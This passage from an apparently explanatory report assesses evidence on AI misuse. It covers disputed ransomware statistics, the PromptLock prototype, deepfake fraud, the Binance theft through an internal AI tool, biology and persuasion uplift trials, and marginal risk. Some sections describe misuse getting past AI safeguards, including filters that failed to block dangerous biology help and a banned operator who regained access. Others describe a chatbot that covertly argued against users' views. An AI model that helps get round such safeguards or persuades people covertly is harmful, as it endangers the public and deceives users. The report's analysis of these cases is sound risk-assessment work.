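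A less obvious problem is that the denominator seems to count attacks by only ten gangs. Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures in a later table of the "top 10 AI associated" gangs, which covers the eight gangs plus Play and Medusa. If the total does leave out all other gangs, 80.83% is the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten, and including attacks by any other gang would lower it.

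The same table does not support the "surge" in AI-driven attacks that the paper describes. The eight gangs had 2,262 events in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, a rise of 0.4%, and their share of the ten-gang total fell from 82% to 81%.

The wording was strongest in the parts most people would read. In the analysis, Siegel and colleagues attributed the events to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the executive summary they wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September 2025, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* told security professionals that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals were deploying AI systems able to run whole campaigns by themselves.

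Security researchers objected later that year. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont, who tracks ransomware gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the paper had no evidence for describing nearly every major gang as using AI. He also objected that it treated Emotet, a long-defunct piece of malware, as AI-driven. Siegel and colleagues had written that Emotet used "AI-like features", and they gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both spread by copying themselves automatically, which doesn't require AI.

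MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company funded the collaboration. The paper also recommended AI-based defences and cited a Safe Security web page to support one of them. These ties were a good reason to check the figure, which would be unsound even without them. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", but the paper could not establish the increase without such a measure.

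Some people who read the original claim may never have seen the withdrawal. TechRadar had published a story saying that 80% of ransomware was powered by AI, and the same writer later covered the paper's withdrawal. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, the second story did not mention or link to the first, which TechRadar had not updated.

### PromptLock, the ransomware with no victims

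Another ransomware story of 2025 was corrected within days. In late August, ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had discovered ransomware that used an AI model to write malicious code as it ran, which it named PromptLock. ESET's researchers had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. A team at New York University (NYU) built it to test whether such an attack was feasible and uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned this two days after its announcement. ESET added a correction to its post on 3 September.

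ESET's press release called PromptLock a proof of concept, and its longer post stated that the program had not appeared in actual attacks. On the day of the press release, however, Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had uncovered it "in the wild". Specialists sometimes use that phrase for any sample found outside a laboratory, but most readers would take it to mean that criminals were using the program against victims. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, who led the NYU paper, said he thought the phrase had helped the story spread and called it "a stroke of luck" that the team had uploaded the file.

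Nobody tried to attack anyone with PromptLock, so it caused no realised harm and was not a near miss. It therefore doesn't count as an AI misuse incident. The OECD's vocabulary covers such cases, and its *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) records no actual harm but a credible potential for it. After the correction, ESET still described PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a defensible description of the software, but a legislator could easily take it to mean that criminals had used it.

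The prototype is still evidence that such an attack is feasible and cheap. Raz's team used open-source software, rented hardware and a freely available AI model. The experiment doesn't show that criminals would prefer this method to ordinary ransomware, which already works well.

The correction could also mislead people. In the same month as ESET's announcement, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. CyberScoop included this case in its story about NYU, but a reader who remembered only that the "AI ransomware" was a university project could wrongly conclude that criminals were not using AI for extortion.

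### From a blog post to a "study"

The AI Incident Database regularly publishes roundups of its new entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published on 2 February, described 108 entries added over three months. One heading read "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include one of the database's editors, later noted that the "study" was an informal blog post. By then other outlets had also called it a study, including TechCentral.ie in *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026).

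The meaning of "industrial" also changed. Atherton had described deepfakes as the front end of "an industrial fraud stack", in which scammers combine cheap fakes, targeted advertising and payment pages into a repeatable process. That phrase describes how scammers work, whereas "industrial scale" describes how much fraud they commit, which the roundup does not estimate.

Judging by their titles, about a quarter of the 108 entries concern scams that used deepfakes or cloned voices. The losses given in those titles range from about $1,080, taken from the owner of a play school in India, to 500 million Swedish kronor, taken from 5,000 investors. Some of the scams date from 2023 or 2024, because the roundup covers whatever editors added during the period. Such a list can show that scammers use the same method in many countries, which was Atherton's main point, but not how common the method is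 or how fast it is growing.

The mix of entries also depends on where editors look. In the May edition of the *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton sorted 109 new entries by type of harm. Scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest category, with 22 entries, followed by political misinformation and influence operations, with 16. But Atherton had been running concentrated searches of news from south-eastern Europe, and nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those searches, scams might not have ranked first.

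The headline may still have been right about the scale of AI-assisted fraud. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. These figures measure the scale of one operation directly, which a count of news stories can't do. But they measure exposure, so a grader would still need to know how much money the users lost.

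### Two readings of Anthropic's biological cases

The same report contained the five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* presented the possible use in weapons as the purpose of the research, saying that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had written that the research "could support" weapons development, and had said of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

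Anthropic made this mistake easier by grouping the cases under the heading of biological misuse. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence and one of the outside experts who reviewed the report before publication, went further, referring to "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in comments to *The New York Times*. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* included both this remark and a warning from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also made clear that Anthropic was not alleging harmful intent.

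The Associated Press made the opposite kind of error in a story that WDBO ran as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, when it reported that Anthropic had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. Anthropic wrote "disrupted", which it defined in its section on conventional weapons as banning every account it could link to the people involved. A company can ban a user after the user has finished the work, and the biological cases show how much Claude did before the bans.

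| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked help with a grant application. The operator of the platform behind the request regained access within days of a ban, and Claude later helped to edit material from the research |
| Avian influenza | Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to weaker ones, which helped for several weeks |
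| Poxviruses | Filters did not stop Claude from drafting a complete grant application |
| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | The work went ahead "largely unimpeded" by filters that Anthropic had designed for other threats |

Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably separate helpful from harmful research at this level, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. A lawmaker who read only the Associated Press story might conclude instead that the existing safeguards were enough.

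### The Binance theft

The size of the loss in the Binance heist was clear, but AI's role was not. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 hackers moved about $6.3 billion out of the cryptocurrency exchange in roughly 20 minutes. *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. The loss would score 4 out of 5 on the MIT financial scale regardless of how much AI contributed.

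*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2 November 2026) connects the theft to the attackers' use of AI. According to the story's summary, security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This belief concerns the group's general habits, and using it to explain one theft repeats the ransomware paper's mistake. The explanation may be correct, but it needs evidence from the theft itself.

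Binance published its own account the next day, in which AI played a different role. Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. The Korea Herald mentioned the AI tool in its headline, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the AI tool was the only new element, that the other steps needed no AI, and that the tool belonged to Binance.

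Binance's account supports a judgement that AI played some part in the theft, but it doesn't establish what would have happened without it. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the internal tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. If the attackers had another way to reach those devices, the AI may have saved them only a few days in a campaign that lasted months; otherwise, the whole theft depended on it. Telling which is true would require technical records from the break-in, many of which Binance holds. Binance also has a stake in the answer, because customers may forgive a novel attack more readily than a familiar one.

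The right policy also depends on where the AI is. Requiring chatbots to refuse to help hackers would not stop a thief from hijacking a company's own AI tool, but limiting what that tool can access might.

Binance said that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. A grader should not subtract this from the loss without knowing where the money came from. If Binance refilled customers' accounts from its own funds, the loss moved from its customers to Binance but did not shrink. Ruth's loss did shrink, because her bank recovered $7,000 of her own money.

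### How research groups choose and grade cases

Think tanks and academic groups usually have more time than journalists, but their results still depend on which cases they select and what they grade. The table compares the ransomware paper with three studies from earlier sections.

| Study | How it selects cases | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, for CSET (2025) | A random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database | How each harm came about |
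| Abraham and colleagues (2026) | All 296 deepfake incidents in the same database | The phase that deepfake harm as a whole has reached |
| Mengesha and colleagues (2026) | A defined group of people at risk over a set period | Whether harm is growing faster than exposure |
| Siegel and colleagues (2025) | Attacks by what appear to be ten selected gangs | Whether each gang uses AI |

Readers can calculate a margin of error for Hoffmann's sample because it is random, which they can't do for the hand-picked cases in company reports. In 24% of the sampled incidents, reports left it unclear whether an ordinary AI product had been misused. The usual formula gives a range of about 18% to 30% for the whole database. This range doesn't apply to AI misuse in general, because journalists and editors had already decided which events would enter the database.

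Using every deepfake entry avoids sampling error but not the effects of uneven news coverage. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that analysts might disagree about the boundaries between phases. Before lawmakers rely on an expert panel to set those boundaries, two panels should grade the same evidence separately to measure how closely they agree.

None of the four studies grades the severity of individual incidents or estimates what each criminal would have done without AI. Their conclusions can help lawmakers decide which kinds of harm to watch, but a claim about a particular fraud or break-in still needs evidence from that case.

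### Dismissals that went too far

Beaumont was right to reject the 80% figure, but he overstated his case when he wrote, during the same dispute, that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" (quoted by Pixel Envy). In August 2025, Anthropic had already publicly described a criminal who used Claude to develop, refine and distribute several kinds of ransomware, a case that Infosecurity Magazine mentioned in its story about PromptLock. Beaumont's remark was deflation by the standard used here, because it made the threat look smaller than the available evidence supported.

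He had better support for his claim about how attackers get in. He wrote that companies that investigate break-ins keep finding stolen passwords and unpatched devices. A year later, Britain's NCSC likewise said that attackers with AI tools were exploiting familiar weaknesses. But the method of entry alone can't show that AI made no difference, because an attacker who enters with a stolen password may still have used AI to find it or to search the victim's network afterwards.

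Later cases also count against the broad dismissal. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates put one victim's stolen data on a public website and demanded a ransom. They threatened to publish files rather than lock them, so a strict definition of ransomware would exclude the case, but the distinction may matter very little to a victim deciding whether to pay.

Anthropic later wrote that the method described in the November 2025 espionage report had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and the NCSC's account of similar tools supports this. In one respect, this spread also weakens Daniel Card's description of the report as a "marketing stunt".

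Other expert assessments were accurate at the time but became misleading when people applied them too broadly. In January 2025, for example, Google said that government-backed hackers had not yet developed new capabilities with Gemini. That same month, a Japanese teenager allegedly used an AI-generated program to break into a company and leak data on 7.3 million customers, according to an entry in Atherton's February roundup. The allegation doesn't contradict Google's statement, but it shows why readers should not have applied that statement to AI and crime in general.

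Expert judgements still appear to conflict. The NCSC saw no new capability for attackers, while Anthropic saw individuals doing what had recently taken whole teams. Both may be right, because the NCSC was describing typical attackers and Anthropic its most notable cases. A lawmaker who relied on only one of these statements could miss a dangerous minority of attackers or mistake that minority for the norm.

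Reassurances about what AI models can't do go out of date especially quickly. Anthropic reported that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. A grader who relies on such a statement should record its date and the models it covered, and check whether the person in the case used one of them.

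## Experiments that measure what AI adds to an attacker's abilities

When an AI company estimates how much its model helped a criminal, it has to guess what the criminal would have done without the model. An uplift trial instead compares people who have AI with people who don't. Researchers give volunteers a task that resembles part of an attack and randomly choose who may use AI. The rest, the control group, do the same task with ordinary tools, usually a search engine. Graders who don't know which volunteers had AI then score the results.

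Random assignment matters because criminals choose their own tools. If skilled hackers take up AI sooner than less skilled ones, hackers who use AI will succeed more often even if it adds nothing to their abilities. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly across the groups with and without AI, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity to estimate or the direction of the effect. A claim of "no uplift" therefore means little until readers know who the volunteers were, what the control group could use and what counted as success.

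### Turning success rates into a contribution

Suppose 2,000 volunteers attempt a task, half of them with AI. In the control group 20 of 1,000 succeed, and in the AI group 30 of 1,000 do. The success rate without AI, p₀, is 2%, and the rate with AI, p₁, is 3%.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 1 percentage point | AI adds 10 successes per 1,000 attempts |
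| Relative risk (RR) | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 1.5 | People with AI succeed 1.5 times as often |
| Excess fraction | (RR − 1) ÷ RR | 0.33 | A third of the AI group's successes exceed the number expected without AI |

If AI raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%, a news story could correctly report an increase of either 50% or one percentage point. The percentage-point increase, called the risk difference, is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. But researchers assign the task to every participant, so their experiments don't measure whether AI leads more people to try. If it does, as Britain's NCSC suggested when it said that AI enabled more attacks, harm will rise by more than the trial implies.

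The result could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for this RR, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.86 to 2.6. That range includes 1, the value at which AI would have no effect. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3%.

If a criminal used AI and succeeded, the excess fraction can be read as a one-in-three chance that the attack would have failed without it, but only under several assumptions. AI must have caused the gap between the groups, rather than chance or a flaw in the trial. The criminal must resemble the volunteers in skill and have used a similar model on a similar task, with a similar alternative to AI and a similar deadline. The grader must also know nothing else that bears on the answer, such as a string of successful attacks from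 before the criminal had AI.

A less obvious assumption is that AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it. Suppose bad advice from the AI ruins the work of 5 of the 20 people who would have succeeded with a search engine. Then only 15 of the AI group's 30 successes would have happened anyway, and the true share that depended on AI is half. If bad advice ruined the work of all 20, all 30 successes would depend on AI. Unless the grader can rule out such failures, the excess fraction is only a minimum estimate of that share.

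### Biology in the laboratory

Bad advice was common in the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. From June to August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work, without human guidance, on tasks that stood in for part of the work of making a virus.

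Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The RR was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show that AI has no effect. At the top of the interval, AI would more than double the success rate, and the excess fraction would be 62%. At the bottom, AI would prevent about three-quarters of the successes.

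The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all five tasks. It gave an RR of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, though choosing the analysis afterwards gave the researchers more freedom to find one. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which gave input on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

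Some people blamed the small benefit on a lack of hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach, and others thought the models were not good enough yet. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations with the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 AI users as making the right choices at a planning stage that required no hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

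Some of the people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of how many novices could manage the hands-on part. Still, the distinction between bad advice and a lack of manual skill matters for policy, because better models can correct bad advice, while a lack of manual skill would limit novices even with much better models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they identified. A new trial would be needed to show whether novices with those models succeed more often.

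### Biology on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the work takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

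The study was small, however. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Another 47, assigned at random, did the coding tasks. The largest gain on any problem set was about fourfold, which is odd if 4.16 is an average. The 4.16 figure may instead be an odds ratio, which overstates the ratio of success rates when success is common. In any case, it measures correct answers rather than completed attacks, so a grader should not use it in the excess-fraction formula for an incident.

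In a larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans for an exercise about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some had an unreleased AI model and others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and nobody carried out any of the plans. The team balanced the groups by experience with language models, but the groups may have differed in other ways unless participants were otherwise assigned at random.

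Gupta and colleagues called an improvement "material" if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both among people who wrote a plan with the model and among people who used the model to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans, and not the biological ones, met this standard.

The experts also judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 68% of the radiological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can therefore give excellent answers without adding much, if people can get almost as far with a search engine. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the radiological result fell below the threshold too, so a result for a model without safeguards may not apply to the version the public can use.

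People in policy debates still cite older studies as evidence that AI adds little to an attacker's abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of them: OpenAI's evaluation of 100 people, which found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both date from early 2024, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so they provide almost no evidence about current models.

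### Persuasion, in conversations and over eight weeks

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than weapons work, because changing someone's mind about a policy is usually harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to either an AI or a human persuader.

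The team paid the human persuaders well. Debaters researched the topics in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and professional canvassers earned £140 an hour. Compared with a neutral chat about something else, AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points. Its lead over human persuaders was smaller:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
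| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against an AI slowed to human speed | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, so a campaign that could hire them would get almost two-thirds of AI's effect per conversation. But it would hold far fewer conversations, because debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and AI took less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. AI may therefore help a large propaganda operation mainly through the amount it can write, rather than any special skill at argument.

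In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

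Without AI, a political campaign can use advertisements as well as human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive.

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to meet the persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

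Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 11 times as large on this scale, rather than 21 times, so the size of the gap depends partly on the measure. If Velez and colleagues measured opinions soon after the open conversation, some of the 21 points would probably have faded later, as in the British experiments.

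The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, which they may have done rarely. The 1-point result therefore combines how persuasive each argument was with how often people heard one. That is the right measure for a propagandist who has tampered with a popular chatbot, but a poor one for fraud, where the victim is often already in a long conversation with the fraudster. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

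*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. This claim fits the eight-week result and the small audiences of many known propaganda networks. But a shift of one or two points would be very hard to detect in an election result, so the lack of visible successes is only weak evidence that AI has no effect.

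### Why hacking is harder to judge

Comparisons of hackers with and without AI are much weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of one newcomer to hacking contests, who used an AI framework, with those of entrants in a national contest who had no AI agents. The newcomer was already a skilled IT professional and might have done well without AI. Larger contests don't solve the problem if everyone may use AI. As *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) explains, the final scores cannot show whether a team succeeded because of the model or the person steering it.

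*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a better design, although it concerns defence. Each participant repairs two insecure programs by hand and two with an AI assistant. They have 30 minutes per program and web access throughout. Hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work. Since everyone works both with and without the assistant, differences in skill largely cancel out. Researchers could measure attackers in the same way on a closed practice network.

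In many cyber evaluations, a model attacks a practice network alone and testers record how far it gets. This shows roughly what the model could do for someone who delegates everything to it, which is close to p₁, but it doesn't measure p₀. The result can overstate what the model adds if a free script could have completed the same attack, or understate it if the model fails alone but could supply the one step a human hacker was missing.

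A model's score when tested alone also doesn't reliably predict what people will achieve with it. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, because the novices didn't make full use of the models' abilities. That gap will probably narrow as AI agents need less steering. Testing a model alone will then be a better way to estimate what an unskilled attacker could do with it, but the test will still need a baseline.

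### Marginal risk and the growing total

The choice of baseline is partly a question of policy. In 2024 it became central to a dispute over open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run or alter the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk: how much an open model adds to the risk that already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of their method:

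1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

If a library book contains the same instructions, restricting a model burdens honest users and barely slows an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues also found that people often disagreed about misuse because they had studied different steps of an attack. For example, showing that a model can write convincing scam emails does not show that email filters will let more of them through. Kapoor and colleagues found existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they did not conclude that open models were safe.

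Using the previous model as the baseline for each new one can hide a large total increase in attackers' success. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without AI, and each new model raises their success rate by a tenth. The first model raises it from 2% to 2.2%, an excess fraction of 9%. Each later model has the same excess fraction over the one before it, so every developer can reasonably call the marginal risk small. By the twelfth model, the success rate is 6.3%, and 68% of the successes exceed what attackers would have managed without AI.

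A trial would be unlikely to detect any single step. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of telling 2.2% from 2%. They could therefore honestly report "no significant difference" in a series of trials while successful attacks tripled.

The marginal comparison with existing models is still right for a developer deciding whether to withhold a new one. If eleven models are already available, the twelfth adds little risk. A legislator deciding whether AI has made attacks more common needs a comparison with no AI. Evaluators can report both by using a fixed baseline, such as a search engine, alongside the latest rival model.

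A comparison made when a model is released can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but warns that later modifications can weaken a model's safeguards. It proposes triggers for repeating the evaluation.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether novices planned a hypothetical biological attack better with Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, than with a baseline model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The sample was small and included a large outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish that, because both could help by the same amount. Low scores on Reflection's grading scheme might support that conclusion,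 but with so few participants the evidence would still be weak.

### Four baselines for one fraud

Suppose a fraudster using a new AI model has a 30% chance of pulling off a particular theft. The model's contribution depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative | Chance of success with it | Excess fraction | What the comparison helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, working alone | 5% | 83% | How much AI has changed what one person can do |
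| Hired help, without AI | 25% | 17% | Whether AI mainly replaces labour that criminals could already buy |
| An older AI model | 20% | 33% | How much the newest generation has added |
| A rival's current model | 29% | 3% | What one company could prevent by refusing |

The right row depends on what else this fraudster could have used. If the rival's model was available, the new model contributed 3%. If every AI company refused, hired help would be the best alternative, and AI as a whole would have contributed 17%. The 83% figure is right only for someone who had no other AI and couldn't hire anyone.

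The best alternative to AI differs between criminals who use the same model. A state-backed hacking group has trained staff, while a teenager may have only a search engine. Price also matters, because hired help may be as good as AI for one theft but far too expensive for a thousand. A grader should therefore compare AI with the alternative across the whole operation, not for a single message.

### From an average to one incident

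Unlike people who commit attacks, volunteers in a trial follow rules, have no fear of arrest and may not care much whether they succeed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. If so, an average for novices could understate what AI adds for the people most likely to do harm. Attackers may also work together, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that AI's effect on groups also needs study.

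A trial usually covers only part of an attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warned against extrapolating their results to a complete project. If AI doubles the success rate at one stage but almost everyone still fails at a later one, the number of completed attacks will barely change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, but it shows why a trial's RR should not be used unadjusted in an estimate of real-world harm.

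Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025. By November, models had stopped making some of the errors that had held participants back, but the trial wasn't published until February 2026. For a case involving a newer model, a grader should treat the trial's result as a rough minimum, unless that model's safeguards would have blocked the requests.

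Evidence about the particular attacker can outweigh any average from experiments. If a hacker failed at the same break-in for months and succeeded on the first day with an AI agent, the agent probably contributed a lot. If the hacker had already carried out ten similar break-ins without AI, the agent probably contributed little, although it may still have saved time.

Even with complete records, AI's contribution is hard to grade when an attack has several sufficient causes. Suppose a gang sets an AI agent and a hired programmer to work on the same target. The agent gets in at noon, and the programmer would have got in by one o'clock. Without the agent, the break-in would have happened an hour later, while the programmer's absence would have made no difference. Neither would count as a cause under a but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without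 it. Yet the victim would have been safe if the gang had had neither. The grader should record that AI carried out the break-in, that its counterfactual contribution was about an hour, and that this contribution was so small because the programmer would have got in anyway.

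## Past security threats that were overstated or understated

People who grade a recent incident rarely find out whether they were right. Assessments of older security threats can be checked, because governments have since declassified estimates, insiders have talked and scientists have published measurements. Four questions apply to every case: what people claimed, what evidence they had, what they decided as a result, and what later evidence showed. The second question makes it possible to judge people by what they knew at the time.

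### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 of its Atlas missiles ready by 1961, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap".

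In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traced the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs to its earlier forecast of about 500 long-range bombers. The Air Force had based the bomber forecast partly on the assumption that the Soviets would want enough to destroy their American targets. CIA economists undermined it by studying the planes' tail numbers, which suggested that the factory built them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, Kaplan wrote, Air Force intelligence essentially kept the 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

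*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the 1958 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, again gave figures of 100 and then 500 missiles. According to a footnote, these numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity and were not estimates of likely stockpiles. This caveat disappeared in public debate. People compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the United States planned to build, as Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

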